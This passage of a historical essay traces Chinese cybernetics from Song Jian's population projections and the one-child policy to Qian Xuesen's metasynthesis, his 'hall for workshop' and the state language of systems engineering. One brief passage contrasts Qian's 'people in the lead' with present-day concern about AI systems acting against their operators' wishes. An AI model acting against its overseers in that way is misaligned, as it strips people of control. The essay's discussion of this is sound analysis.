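| 3 | 950 | 1,550 | 2,375 | 3,563 |
| 2 | 950 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 950 | 1,050 | 875 | 438 |

If each woman has two children, every generation is the same size as the one before, but the total population still grows by more than half because 500 million young people move up into age groups that used to hold 300 million and 150 million. If each woman has one child, the total still rises for 25 years. By year 50 it has fallen below its starting point, but 500 million of the 875 million people are over 50, twice as many as are between 25 and 49.

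If planners could set the number of births directly, this country would pass the engineers' test of controllability. Births change the youngest group at once, the middle group one step later and the oldest group one step after that, so the controllability matrix has rank 3. But the test allows even a negative number of births as an input, and in a real country couples decide how many children to have, so the government has to win their cooperation.

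### The path to the one-child policy

Li Guangyuan showed the team's projections at a population symposium in Chengdu in December 1979. In January 1980 the three men published them in an economics journal and recommended a limit of one child. They also sent the paper to Qian, who endorsed it and forwarded it to the head of the birth planning administration. In February the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, set a ceiling of 1.2 billion people for the year 2000. The *People's Daily* printed the team's results in March. In April a commission of politicians and specialists concluded that China needed a one-child policy to reach Deng's target for income per head.

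The Central Committee announced the policy in September in an open letter to Party members. It repeated the 1.2 billion ceiling and asked members to "take the lead" in having only one child, according to the translation reproduced in The China Project's *One of the most troubling social policies of modern times* (2023).

Staying under the ceiling did not require such a strict limit. In Song's own projections, a fertility rate of 1.5 kept the population below 1.2 billion permanently. In 1985 the demographer John Bongaarts and the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh calculated that two children per couple would also have met the target if couples married later and waited longer between births. Delay helps because it lengthens the time between generations. If mothers are 30 on average instead of 25, a century includes just over three generations instead of four.

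The stricter limit came from the view of Song's team that China's best population was 700 million or less. Palladium writes that the team wanted to reach that level within a decade, but the team's own projections rule this out, since they show more than a billion people in 2000 even with one child per woman. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) gives a date of around 2080, which is more plausible. The team based the 700 million figure on estimates of natural resources, living standards and ecological balance, not on the age equation, which could show how long it would take to reach that population but not whether it was desirable.

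### How people responded to control

The equation does not describe how people respond when a government tries to change b. Unlike a missile, Chinese farmers had a stake in the outcome, because they relied on their children, above all their sons, for labour and for support in old age. The American radio programme Marketplace (2010) reports that Liang Zhongtang, a researcher from Shanxi province, warned before the policy began that rural families would not accept a single child.

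Some couples did not comply with the one-child limit, and officials turned to force. According to Whyte, Wang and Cai, Chinese clinics performed 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices in 1983 alone. From 1984, most rural couples whose first child was a girl were allowed to have a second. Resistance in the villages had given the government a kind of feedback that Song's model did not include.

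People's responses also changed quantities that the model held fixed, including h(x), the ages at which women have children. Campaigns in the 1970s had pressed couples to marry late, but after 1980 officials concentrated on the number of births, and a new marriage law made it easier for couples to insist on marrying younger. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Fertility rose in 1981, a year after the policy began, which shows how little control the government had over its chosen input. Whyte, Wang and Cai attribute at least 16 per cent of the rise to earlier marriage.

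Another was f, the female share. Parents who could have only one child, or only one more, often wanted a boy, and as ultrasound spread many aborted girls. A controller also depends on accurate measurements, but the policy gave families good reason to hide births or give children away, which made the population count less reliable. Palladium describes these unregistered "black children", many of whom had no access to schools or medical care.

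Some control theorists recognized that there should be limits on how far a planner may push fertility. The abstract of *Bilinear Optimal Control with Constraints in Population Systems*, a paper in a Chinese automation journal, places "psychological and stability constraints" on the fertility rate. ("Bilinear" means that the input multiplies the state, as b multiplies the number of women, whereas the force on a cart is added.) Constraints of this kind still treat fertility as something the planner sets.

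Later events cast doubt on that assumption. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and then offered incentives to have them. Births rose briefly in 2016, but by 2025 the birth rate was less than half its 2016 level. Wang Feng and colleagues (2018) criticise what they call "spreadsheet demography" as tied to outdated theories and "divorced from social and cultural realities". Their criticism is of demographers generally, but it fits Song's projections, which held fertility constant for a century even though China's fertility had just halved in ten years.

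Liang eventually got permission to try a two-child rule, with late marriage and spacing, in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi. Its population grew by about 21 per cent between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, compared with about 25 per cent for China as a whole. One county is weak evidence, since people may have moved away, but this was the kind of test Chen Yun had recommended in his slogan.

### How much the model mattered

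Greenhalgh has made the best-known case that Song's model changed policy. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that the resources and self-confidence of defence science allowed him to rework the Club of Rome's ideas "boldly and arbitrarily" and to persuade China's leaders that one child for nearly everyone was the only solution. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Just One Child*, a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policy and treated people like missiles. She writes that Song "wowed" the audience at key meetings with computer projections. Knight goes further and writes that Song's research led directly to the one-child policy.

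Demographers and political scientists give more weight to what came before. Mao had suggested a ministry of birth control in 1957, complaining that China planned its production of cloth, tables and steel but not of people. From the early 1970s the government ran a compulsory "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which limited urban couples to two children and rural couples to three. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. Song was still working on missiles for most of that time. In April 1978, shortly before he left for Helsinki, the official weekly Peking Review (1978) was already praising a county in Jiangsu for slowing its population growth. White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*,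 treats the one-child policy as the culmination of a process that began in 1949.

The dates support this view on one point. Whyte, Wang and Cai find that Chinese leaders were considering a one-child limit in 1978. Female sterilisations rose from 2.5 million to 5.3 million in 1979, and nearly all of them must have taken place before Li Guangyuan presented anything in Chengdu. The leaders had decided to tighten control of births without seeing population projections from the missile ministry, because they were desperate to raise income per head.

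Greenhalgh's case is stronger on the choice between one child and two. She writes that the appeal to science "broke a political logjam", which is a more modest claim than hijacking. Whyte, Wang and Cai, who rely on her research, say that the projections gave the leaders a "purportedly scientific rationale" for an even stricter limit. A rationale can matter a great deal when leaders are divided over how far to go, and Song had a computer, a famous patron and the prestige of the missile programme, advantages no demographer could match. He probably did not cause the tightening, but he may well have made the difference between a harsh two-child limit and an extreme one-child limit.

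Song Jian's data were poor. He took 2.3 as the fertility rate for 1978, well below the 2.7 or 2.8 in the series that Whyte, Wang and Cai use. Over a hundred-year projection, that gap amounts to hundreds of millions of people. His audience could do little to check his results, because few people outside the military had access to computers that could run the model.

The policy's effect is also disputed. Officials later credited it with preventing 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai trace the figure to an official study that drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it to estimate birth rates without birth planning. The line gives 28.4 births per thousand people for 1998. In that year, the average was 22.0 in sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programme. The study had also counted prevented births from 1970, and officials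 later moved the start to 1980, crediting the one-child policy with the earlier campaign's effect.

Even the 1970s campaign may have lowered fertility less than its harshness suggests. Whyte, Wang and Cai believe that coercion was the main reason fertility fell in that decade, but Babiarz, Ma and colleagues estimate that the campaign lowered fertility by 0.88 births per woman, or 27 per cent of China's modern fertility decline. They also link the campaign to 200,000 previously uncounted missing girls.

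Song's career did not suffer, and from 1985 he headed the State Science and Technology Commission. With the premier, Zhao Ziyang, he led the 863 Programme, a large state investment in high technology that began in March 1986. Jiang Xinsong, whose petition for robots had failed in 1972, became chief scientist of the programme's automation branch. Song's move from missile control to helping run Chinese science is better evidence for the lineage explanation than any shared vocabulary.

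### The fashion for the "three theories"

Outside the ministries, cybernetics became a craze. Chinese intellectuals grouped it with systems theory and information theory as the "three theories" (*san lun*, 三论). The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's version of systems theory is a search for principles common to all organised wholes, from cells to societies. Information theory, which the American engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, is the study of how much information a message carries and how much a noisy channel can transmit. After three decades in which Marxism had been the only permitted theory of society, the three theories gave intellectuals a new vocabulary that was fairly safe to use because it had the standing of natural science.

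In 1980 China Central Television broadcast a course on systems engineering, and Qian gave the first lecture. Alvin Toffler, the American author of *The Third Wave*, visited Beijing in 1983, and Zhao Ziyang took up his idea that a poor country might skip part of the industrial age and go straight to an information economy. Literary critics also adopted systems ideas, and in 1984 Lin Xingzhai analysed Ah Q, the antihero of Lu Xun's story, as a system of interacting character traits. Qian damaged his reputation by promoting research on children who could supposedly read with their ears. He wrote in 1988 that extrasensory perception might lead to a scientific revolution greater than relativity and quantum mechanics.

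The most ambitious use of the new theories was to explain Chinese history. Jin Guantao, who had trained as a chemist, and his wife Liu Qingfeng wanted to know why imperial China had lasted two thousand years without becoming a different kind of society. They borrowed the idea of "ultrastability" from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who had built a machine with a second mechanism besides ordinary feedback. When a disturbance was too large for the feedback and some vital quantity left its permitted range, the machine kept changing its internal connections until it reached a stable arrangement.

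Jin and Liu saw imperial China as three subsystems that stabilised one another: an economy of landlords and peasants, a centralised bureaucracy and Confucian ideology. In ordinary times each corrected faults in the others. The bureaucracy restrained the landlords, for example, and Confucian education supplied the bureaucracy with loyal officials. But corruption and the concentration of land slowly grew beyond what these corrections could contain, until rebellion brought the dynasty down. The collapse helped preserve the system, because it also destroyed the corrupt officials and great estates, and the surviving scholars then rebuilt the state on the same Confucian model.

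The theory explains why successive dynasties rose and fell in similar ways, and it gives ideology a more active role than orthodox Marxism did. Its weakness, a common one in such analogies, is a lack of measurement. Ashby's machine had measurable quantities with known limits, but Jin and Liu could only infer that a dynasty had reached its limit from the fact that it fell. Their readers were less interested in the Ming dynasty than in whether China could still break the cycle. Jin also edited *Towards the Future*, a popular book series that introduced young readers to systems theory, cybernetics and many other subjects. He used cybernetics to criticise a system that corrected itself too well, which is hard to reconcile with any view of the Chinese cybernetic tradition as simply a tool of state control.

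Li Keqiang, later China's premier, used cybernetics in a way that suited government better. As a student at Peking University, he wrote several articles on cybernetics and information. Knight quotes his description of a "rule of law machine" that "along with the society it controls, constitutes an artificial open system". In such a system, statutes set the goal, courts and officials detect and correct departures from it, and legislators use reports of the results to decide what to amend. This is an attractive picture for a country rebuilding its legal system after the Cultural Revolution. But it treats society as separate from the law and controlled by it, and it leaves open who corrects the machine. Much of Li's generation was reading the same books, so a student essay is weak evidence of what he believed as premier thirty years later.

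Qian had earlier said that successful planning required computers, and by the end of the decade he had added a political condition. According to the online magazine ChinaFile, he published an essay on 15 April 1989 that described Chinese society as a huge system with economic, political and ideological parts, the same three that Jin and Liu had used. He warned that if the three did not develop in harmony, the whole system would pass "from order to disorder, chaos, and collapse". The ousted reformist leader Hu Yaobang died the same day, and students began to gather in Tiananmen Square.

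## Qian's theory of complex systems and of human-led machines, 1980 to 2017

Qian's essay of April 1989 drew on a theory he had been developing since the early 1980s, when he gave up his administrative posts in the defence industry. From January 1986 he ran a regular seminar at Institute 710, the aerospace institute of Yu Jingyuan, who had worked on the population model with Song Jian. Its subject was what all systems have in common, and one of its main problems was why methods that could guide a missile worked so badly on societies. In 1979 Qian had called society a "giant system". He later amended this to "complex giant system" and finally to "open complex giant system" (*kaifang de fuza juxitong*, 开放的复杂巨系统), according to *The Formation of the Concept "Open Complex Giant System"* (2004).

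### Why missile methods fail for societies

Qian and Yu published the finished concept in early 1990 with Dai Ruwei, an automation researcher who had helped translate *Engineering Cybernetics* into Chinese. They called a system open if it exchanges energy, matter or information with its surroundings, giant if it has thousands of parts or more, and complex if those parts are of many kinds, form several levels and affect one another in many ways.

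| Class of system | Example | How to study it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small or large | A measuring instrument, a factory | Work out the whole from the interactions of its parts |
| Simple giant | A laser | Average over the parts |
| Open complex giant | The brain, an ecosystem, a society | Metasynthesis |

A system can have many parts and still be easy to describe. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but they are of few kinds and collide in simple ways, so a physicist can use temperature and pressure instead of tracking each molecule. A society has far fewer members, but an average hides how they differ from one another, organise themselves into families, firms and ministries, and act on what they know.

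The engineers' equation x' = Ax + Bu is hard to apply to an economy for a different reason. Someone has to find the coefficients in the matrix A, and a model with 1,000 variables has a million of them. Forty years of annual statistics on every variable supply only 40,000 numbers, so many different matrices would fit the record equally well but give different forecasts. Missile designers avoid this problem because they get most of their coefficients from physics and wind tunnel tests.

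Qian, Yu and Dai also criticised more sophisticated tools. They thought game theory, the mathematics of how rational opponents choose their moves, was a good framework for studying society but simplified people's psychology and behaviour too much to handle real social problems. They said the same of system dynamics, the method behind *The Limits to Growth*, although ten years earlier Qian had endorsed a population model that held people's behaviour fixed for a century.

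Others reached similar verdicts. Miao Dongsheng, a philosopher at Renmin University in Beijing, writes in *系统科学的难题与突破点*, an article on the problems of systems science, that applying modern control theory to living things had produced no substantial results, and that "social cybernetics" hardly counted as a discipline. Outside China, disappointment with mathematical models of energy, population and the environment had already led to what *Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling* (Gu and Tang, 2005) calls "soft" approaches. The best known is the British management scientist Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology, in which the people involved first work out what the problem is, since they often disagree about it. Qian was less willing than Checkland to give up large computer models.

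Qian lowered his expectations of forecasting. *学习“钱学森的科学思想”*, an admiring survey of his thought by the Peking University geographer Ma Ainai, quotes him conceding that his theory allows only fairly short-term forecasts of an open complex giant system. After a while, he writes, researchers must observe the system again and adjust their method. This brought him closer to Chen Yun's approach of "crossing the river by feeling the stones", which he had once rejected.

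### Metasynthesis and the grain subsidy

Qian called his method for such systems metasynthesis (*zonghe jicheng*, 综合集成), or in full "metasynthesis from the qualitative to the quantitative". According to the abstract of the 1993 English version, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the Study of Open Complex Giant System*, it is "the only feasible alternative" to reductionism, the practice of explaining a whole through its separate parts.

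The 1990 paper illustrates the method with a problem in economic policy. In 1979 the government raised the price it paid farmers for quota grain by a fifth and increased the premium for grain above the quota from 30 to 50 per cent, but it did not change the price of city grain rations. The state budget covered the difference, and the cost grew alarmingly as harvests improved.

Suppose the state sells grain in the cities at 300 yuan a tonne, and pays farmers 360 yuan a tonne for quota grain and 540 yuan for anything above the quota. If a county delivers exactly its quota of 1,000 tonnes, the subsidy is 60,000 yuan. If it delivers 1,500 tonnes in a good year, the extra 500 tonnes cost the state another 120,000 yuan, so buying 50% more grain triples the subsidy.

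Yu and colleagues at Institute 710 studied how to reduce the subsidy. Economists, managers and systems engineers first discussed where the burden came from and what might relieve it. Their hypothesis, which at this stage was only informed opinion, was that the state would have to raise city food prices and wages together.

The team then collected data on harvests, prices, wages, household spending and the budget, and built a model connecting them. On the computer they could try many combinations of price and wage rises and see how each affected the deficit, the money supply and living standards. The experts judged whether the results were believable and asked for changes to the model or its assumptions. The team repeated this cycle until the experts were satisfied, and the conclusion then stood as the best available for the time being.

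The invented county shows why the experts could not leave the answer to the computer. Raising the city grain price to cover the full cost of 1,500 tonnes would save the budget 180,000 yuan. But the state employed most city workers, and raising their wages enough to compensate them fully would use up the savings. A smaller wage rise would save money by making workers poorer. A model can calculate this trade-off, but somebody has to decide how much hardship to accept for a balanced budget. The government did not raise the price of city grain rations until 1991, so the study did not settle the matter quickly.

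Stopping when the experts agree is a weak point of the method, because people can agree without being right. Five economists might forecast growth of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 per cent, then hear the average in each round and move halfway towards it. After five rounds their forecasts would be within an eighth of a percentage point of one another, at about 8 per cent, though they would have learned nothing about the economy. Metasynthesis is supposed to prevent this by bringing new calculations into every round. That helps only if the calculations can contradict the experts, and modellers who build the experts' hypotheses into the equations will tend to get results that agree with them.

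Differences in rank make the problem worse. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force in the 1950s, experts give their estimates anonymously so that nobody defers to the most senior person. The basic description of metasynthesis does not require anonymity, although the experts would often include officials and their subordinates. Dai and a younger colleague, Wang Danli, did publish papers in 2001 and 2002 on how the thinking of an expert group converges.

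### The "hall for workshop"

Early in 1992 Qian proposed an institution to carry out the method, the "hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering" (*zonghe jicheng yantaoting*, 综合集成研讨厅). It would combine experts, stored data and documents, and networked computers into one problem-solving system. Qian had in mind the academic seminar and the military command centre, where officers already tested plans in simulated battles.

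Qian also wanted the state to have an overall design department like the one in the missile programme. According to Ma, his scheme covered ten areas of national construction, from democracy and law to culture and the environment. She proposed more in 1996, with his approval, bringing the total to 16. Her own later version has 23, including the armed forces, the media and population.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China funded the largest attempt to build a hall, a four-year project to support decisions about the national economy. Gu Jifa and Tang Xijin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on it with groups from three universities. Before the work began, the project's leaders asked them how to combine the opinions of experts who flatly disagree, and how to combine existing models into a new one for an unfamiliar problem. These are the two hardest steps of metasynthesis, and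 the theory had not explained how to do either.

The project ended in July 2003. In September the team demonstrated its prototype to specialists from Europe, North America and Japan at an international research institute near Vienna. The test question was how SARS would affect China's economic growth that year. It was topical but relatively easy to forecast, because the epidemic had ended two months earlier and China had already produced most of the year's output.

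Gu and Tang themselves admitted that "satisfying and convincing results have not yet been gained" for the real economy. Li and Zhu quote this sentence in *Soft OR in China* (2014), a critical report on operational research, and add that nobody knows whether the expensive project will ever make a real difference.

Other groups built halls for narrower purposes. *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering* (Wang, Zheng and Liu, 2021) describes a design for military strategy at the National Defence University and a water-management platform from an aerospace institute. Engineers also designed halls for electricity planning and for scheduling the eastern route of the canal system that carries water from south to north. In most of these cases the users share a goal and can measure whether they have reached it, as the missile engineers could.

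Wang and colleagues acknowledge that use of the hall stayed limited. They blame the technology of the time and poor understanding of the idea, and expect big data, cloud computing and AI to revive it. All three work at Dai's own institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Wang Danli wrote with him about expert groups, so their optimism is unsurprising. Li and Zhu instead argue that a technocratic approach that cannot deal with conflicts of interest has held back operational research in China. The grain subsidy supports their argument, because a faster computer would not have resolved the conflict between farmers, city workers and the finance ministry, who wanted different things.

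### People in the lead

Qian and Dai's formula for the hall was *renji jiehe, yi ren wei zhu* (人机结合，以人为主), "combine people and machines, with people in the lead". Computers would store, search and calculate, while people would choose the questions, propose the hypotheses and judge the results.

Qian's reasons came from noetic science (*siwei kexue*, 思维科学), a proposed science of thinking that he promoted from the early 1980s. He distinguished logical thinking from thinking in images and from sudden inspiration. A doctor who recognises an illness as the patient walks in, for example, is thinking in images, and usually cannot say which rules led to the diagnosis. Expert systems, the fashionable AI programs of the 1980s, consisted largely of rules that programmers had obtained by interviewing specialists. Qian concluded that such programs would miss most of what the specialists knew. He thought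 AI would advance when scientists understood thinking in images.

Qian was right about expert systems, whose builders ran into this difficulty. He was less right that the remedy was a theory of thinking in images, since neural networks later learned to recognise handwriting, faces and tumours from large numbers of examples, and their designers built them without such a theory.

Qian also planned an education for the people who would lead such machines. He wanted children to start school at four and finish at eighteen with a thesis of master's standard and a knowledge of science, engineering, philosophy and art. He expected that, with computers to handle the information, they would be able to master a new profession in a week. Ma, who drew up a year-by-year timetable for this schooling, thinks a week is too short for someone moving from the humanities to medicine. Qian called the result of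 this education "metasynthetic wisdom" (*dacheng zhihui*, 大成智慧). In *On Qian Xuesen's Theory of Metasynthetic Wisdom*, Qian Xuemin (2002) identifies its core as the union of science and technology with philosophy, and treats the combined thinking of people and computers as one means of achieving it.

Qian put "people in the lead" because machines could not do the most important part of the work. The phrase sounds much like today's demand that AI stay under human control, and an advocate of the lineage explanation would naturally start here, but present-day warnings about loss of control concern machines that can do that part of the work and may then act against their operators' wishes. Improvements in computers therefore weaken Qian's argument for human control and strengthen the present-day one.

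The design of the hall reflects this. Ma's version includes a security layer that covers user behaviour, access rights, data and networks, to guard against people who misuse the system or break into it. The layer does not address programs that pursue aims of their own, which would have been an unusual risk to plan for with the software of the 1990s.

The formula was not unique to China. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results while computers do the routine work in between. *System Science and Complexity(Ⅰ)*, a Chinese survey of the field, nevertheless presents the combination of human and computer intelligence as the distinguishing feature of research on open complex giant systems. It compares this research with work at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where researchers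 simulate simple agents interacting and watch what patterns emerge. The combination does distinguish Qian's approach from the Santa Fe simulations, which can run unattended, but Licklider had also proposed it.

Qian worried little about what governments might do with computers. In 1979 he proposed to the National People's Congress an archive of the people's ideas and suggestions that officials could search by computer. Wang Hongzhe also cites a 1984 article on technology and surveillance, in which Qian and a co-author, Wu Shihuan, argued that the working class could take over the bourgeoisie's tools and use them for socialism. Qian saw a danger in the wrong class holding the tools, but he did not address whether officials of the right class might abuse them.

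### Paranormal abilities and the history of Chinese AI

Qian's interest in children who could supposedly read with their ears was part of the same programme, because an account of thinking would have to include any unknown powers of the mind. He divided all knowledge into eleven sciences. One of them, alongside noetic science, was "somatic science" (*renti kexue*, 人体科学), the study of the human body as an open complex giant system. It covered ordinary physiology and Chinese medicine, but also the breathing and meditation exercises known as *qigong* and paranormal abilities.

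In their 1990 paper, Qian, Yu and Dai write that they distilled metasynthesis from three bodies of research, on the economy, on geography and on the human body, the last of which explicitly includes *qigong* and paranormal abilities. This shows that Qian's standards of evidence were uneven, which matters because metasynthesis relies heavily on experts knowing which evidence to trust. It does not refute the method, which can be judged by how it performs on grain prices.

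It was common at the time to combine systems theory with an interest in the paranormal. One follower of Qian's systems theory, Chang Yuan, researched both legal systems and paranormal powers. In the late 1980s Chang belonged to a circle in Changping, outside Beijing, that met to discuss systems theory, the science of the body and *qigong*. The poet Hai Zi, another member, taught cybernetics at a law university and helped to organise a national conference on legal systems, where Qian gave the keynote address.

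Textbooks have begun to present Qian's cybernetics and his somatic science together as a distinct chapter in the history of Chinese AI. *Between the Human and the Machinic* (2025), a study of his ideas on human and machine thinking, warns against taking this for granted and calls somatic science a pseudoscience. It gives the example of *lingjing* (灵境), "spirit realm", Qian's name for virtual reality. Admirers have rediscovered the word as an early vision of the "metaverse", but for Qian it was part of a theory of how to manage a giant system of people and machines. *Between the Human and the Machinic* argues that his lasting importance lies in this work on systems for governing society and the state.

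The early history of AI in China supports the warning. In the late 1970s, the mathematician Wu Wenjun found a way to prove theorems of geometry by turning them into polynomial equations. This was AI by any definition, and it used nothing from noetic science. Jiang Xinsong's robots came out of industrial automation. Qian wrote a great deal about intelligent machines but did not build one or devise an algorithm for one.

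### From Dai Ruwei to "AI 2.0"

Dai Ruwei is the clearest link between Qian and AI research. He translated Qian's first book, co-wrote the 1990 paper, and worked on recognizing handwritten Chinese characters, a standard AI problem. AI researchers in China met the theory in their own literature in 1991, when the journal *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence* opened an issue with an article by Qian on open complex giant systems, followed by one by Dai on the technology of metasynthesis.

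In January 1997 Dai and Song Jian chaired a four-day meeting on the subject near Beijing. Nearly fifty specialists attended, from fields ranging from meteorology to philosophy, including Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research at Tsinghua. Dai later wrote about Qian's contribution to systems science and noetic science, and a 2007 book about metasynthetic wisdom in cyberspace carried both men's names. Dai explicitly acknowledged his debt to Qian, which was more for the combination of people and machines than for the mathematics of control.

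Wang Feiyue is a less direct heir. He trained in the United States, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, under the control engineer George Saridis, and later joined the Institute of Automation, where Dai worked. In 2004 he proposed "parallel systems" for managing systems too complex to model exactly, such as a city's traffic. Engineers build an artificial city on a computer, with simulated drivers who choose their own routes. They test different traffic-light timings there and apply the most promising one to the real streets. Sensors record what the real drivers do, and the engineers use this data to correct the artificial city, which keeps running alongside the real one.

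Wang started from the same difficulty as Qian, that nobody can write reliable equations for a system full of people, and he also answered it with repeated correction. But he moved much of the work from the experts to the computer. In a parallel system, simulated experiments largely replace the debate that simulations inform in metasynthesis. His artificial societies also clearly resemble work from Santa Fe. The shared institute and problem make some influence from Qian likely, but Wang's American training and the simulation methods of the time could explain most of the design.

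The computer scientist Pan Yunhe is less closely connected to Qian's work. He studied architecture, then turned to computing at Zhejiang University and made his name with programs that helped design textile patterns. In his 2016 article "Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0" he argued that the internet, cheap sensors and large stores of data had changed what AI could be. He named five directions for research: learning from big data; "crowd intelligence" that draws on many people over the internet; reasoning across text, images and sound; hybrids of human and machine intelligence; and autonomous machines.

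Two of the five directions resemble Qian's ideas. Crowd intelligence is similar to his workshop hall, but without a shared room, and the hybrids resemble his combination of people and machines. But Pan's case for them rests on recent technology, and by 2016 researchers in many countries were building systems that kept a person in the loop. His fifth direction, autonomous machines such as driverless vehicles and drones, conflicts with the idea that people should always take the lead. The government included all five directions in its national AI plan of July 2017.

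## How "controllable" became a word of state security, 1989 to 2020

The army cleared Tiananmen Square seven weeks after Qian had warned of disorder and collapse. In 1991 the leadership awarded Qian the First-Level Model Hero Prize, China's highest honour for a scientist. According to ChinaFile, propaganda officials launched a "Learn from Qian Xuesen" campaign at around the same time, and the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, began to teach his ideas. Knight, following the historian Ning Wang, attributes this partly to politics, since the Party still needed educated people to modernise the country and Qian was an eminent scientist whose loyalty nobody doubted. Officials who praised systems thinking in the 1990s were therefore also showing admiration for a scientist the Party had held up as a model.

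Over the next thirty years, the language of systems spread through Chinese government, often with Qian's name attached. So did the word "controllable", which officials applied to chips, software and suppliers. The two developed largely separately, which makes the lineage explanation much weaker than it would be if the second had grown out of the first.

### Social management

In November 1993 the Central Committee resolved to strengthen the government's "social management" (*shehui guanli*, 社会管理) functions, to keep the economy running normally and society in order. The state was giving up direct control of much of the economy and needed new ways to supervise people whose workplaces had until then handed out public goods and kept track of their politics.

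The evidence is thin for Knight's claim that Song Jian and Qian directly inspired the concept. One of Knight's sources, Hoffman's *Programming China* (2017), interprets Party rule as a self-regulating system, but it also shows that the term "social management" is older than Qian's writings on society. A 1958 Party directive described the new rural communes recruiting their members "extensively to participate in social management". In 1977, a year before Qian's article on systems engineering, the Marxist theorist Yu Guangyuan wrote that social management would need technologies drawn from modern natural science.

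Better evidence for the link comes from a 1984 lecture series on new technology for Party and government officials. Qian told the officials that applying systems engineering to society would require targets and facilities for analysis, a professional team with defined duties, an overall design, and a senior official with the authority to command. Song argued in his summary that advances in science since the 1940s had changed how "social management agencies" worked. The two men had offered the idea to China's leaders, under this name, nine years before the 1993 resolution, but neither Hoffman nor Knight shows that the drafters took it from them.

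A government research report published by China Daily (2018) gives a different origin, describing a shift after 1992 from the management of public order to social management, and then to "social governance". The authorities had begun to coordinate the police with other public bodies in the 1980s, and on this account social management was an extension of police work. That fits what the term covered around 2011, when the leadership was worried about the rising number of protests. According to the human rights group Dui Hua, social management at that time included supervising social organisations, building a "service-oriented" government and assessing the risk that a decision would cause unrest.

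In 1995 Jiang Zemin, the Party leader and a former minister of electronics, called for faster "informatization, automation and intelligent-ization" of economic and social management. The police began a national computer network, Golden Shield, in 1998, and by 2006 it connected 90 per cent of local police organisations. From 2004 some cities also divided their neighbourhoods into small areas called grids. A grid manager reports a problem, such as a broken street lamp or a quarrel between neighbours, and the system passes it to the agency responsible. This is a feedback loop, and Hoffman describes social management as a whole in similar terms, but the description also fits ordinary police work, such as a constable walking a beat and reporting to the station.

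In November 2013 the Central Committee replaced "management" with "governance" (*zhili*, 治理). *From social management to social governance* (He, 2016) traces the term to discussions among Chinese academics since 1999 about sharing public tasks between the state and citizens. Systems theory may have influenced how officials understood social management, but "governance" came from another discipline.

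### Reform as a piece of systems engineering

Zhao Ziyang's government described economic reform as "systems engineering" (*xitong gongcheng*, 系统工程) in the 1980s, and later leaders kept the phrase. In November 2013 Xi told the Central Committee that deepening reform was a complex piece of systems engineering that one or a few ministries could not manage. He used this to justify a new leading group responsible for the "overall design" (*zongti sheji*, 总体设计) of reform. The same term appears in the name of the missile programme's overall design department (*zongti shejibu*), and the reasoning is also the same, that somebody must have authority over the parts because they conflict.

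The resemblance suggests a link, but the leading group consisted of politicians, while Qian had wanted experts with computer models. *Xitong gongcheng* has also become an ordinary expression for any large job with many connected parts. A year later Xi used it in this broad sense to describe the rule of law.

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, left the clearest acknowledgement of Qian. Hoffman quotes Hu telling Qian in 2008 that he remembered hearing him lecture in the early 1980s on the need to "give overall consideration to all factors involved". Hu connected this to his own policy of "scientific development". This is good evidence that Qian's ideas reached a future leader, but weaker evidence that they shaped the policy, because Hu was paying his respects to a 96-year-old national hero, and advice to consider all the factors is too general to determine what a government does.

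"Top-level design" (*dingceng sheji*, 顶层设计), the Party's term for planning reform as a whole from the centre, has a less certain origin. It appeared in the Party's proposals for the Twelfth Five-Year Plan in October 2010. In April 2011 the economic official Liu He told a conference of foreign and Chinese businesspeople and scholars that reform needed overall planning and top-level design. *Top-level Design for Supremacy*, a study of economic policy under Xi, traces Xi's interest in the approach to 2010.

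A 1990 American standard, which Thayer cites in a glossary of software engineering, lists "top-level design" as another name for architectural design. This is the stage at which engineers decide which hardware and software components a system will have and how they will connect. The Chinese phrase may well be a translation of the English one. If so, it came from American software engineering rather than Chinese missile engineering.

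The economists who adopted the term used it for ordinary policy problems. In *Thoughts on 'top-level design'*, Xia (2012) applied it to eight issues, including land, urbanisation, resource prices and state-owned enterprises. Xia, who worked at a State Council research centre, argued that incomplete reform had sharpened conflicts of interest and that the country again faced a critical moment. The argument for central planning here is political, namely that groups that profit from a half-finished reform will block the rest unless someone above them intervenes.

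At the end of 2012 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that top-level design and "crossing the river by feeling the stones" formed a dialectical unity. Qian had cited satellite engineering when he rejected the second phrase, Chen Yun's slogan. Xi kept both approaches, with local experiments inside a central plan, and justified the combination in Marxist terms.

In October 2020 the Central Committee made the "systems mindset" (*xitong guannian*, 系统观念) one of the principles of the next five-year plan. It asked officials to think ahead, plan for the whole country and advance all parts of the work together. This fits Qian's systems engineering, but Hoffman points out that holism and the idea that everything is connected also belong to the Party's own philosophy. She thinks this natural affinity helped the Party absorb systems theory. The overlap also makes the theory's influence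 very hard to measure, since Party leaders might have used much the same words without it.

### The fear of foreign chips and software

The other vocabulary came from China's dependence on foreign technology. *Cyberspace Governance in China* (Lee, 2022) reports that even the equipment and software that filtered the country's internet traffic came from American companies, notably Cisco. The chip designer Hu Weiwu, interviewed for state television in *CPC delegate Hu Weiwu* (Liu and Gong, 2022), describes a whole industry built on two foreign platforms: Windows with Intel chips, and Android with chips based on designs from the British firm Arm.

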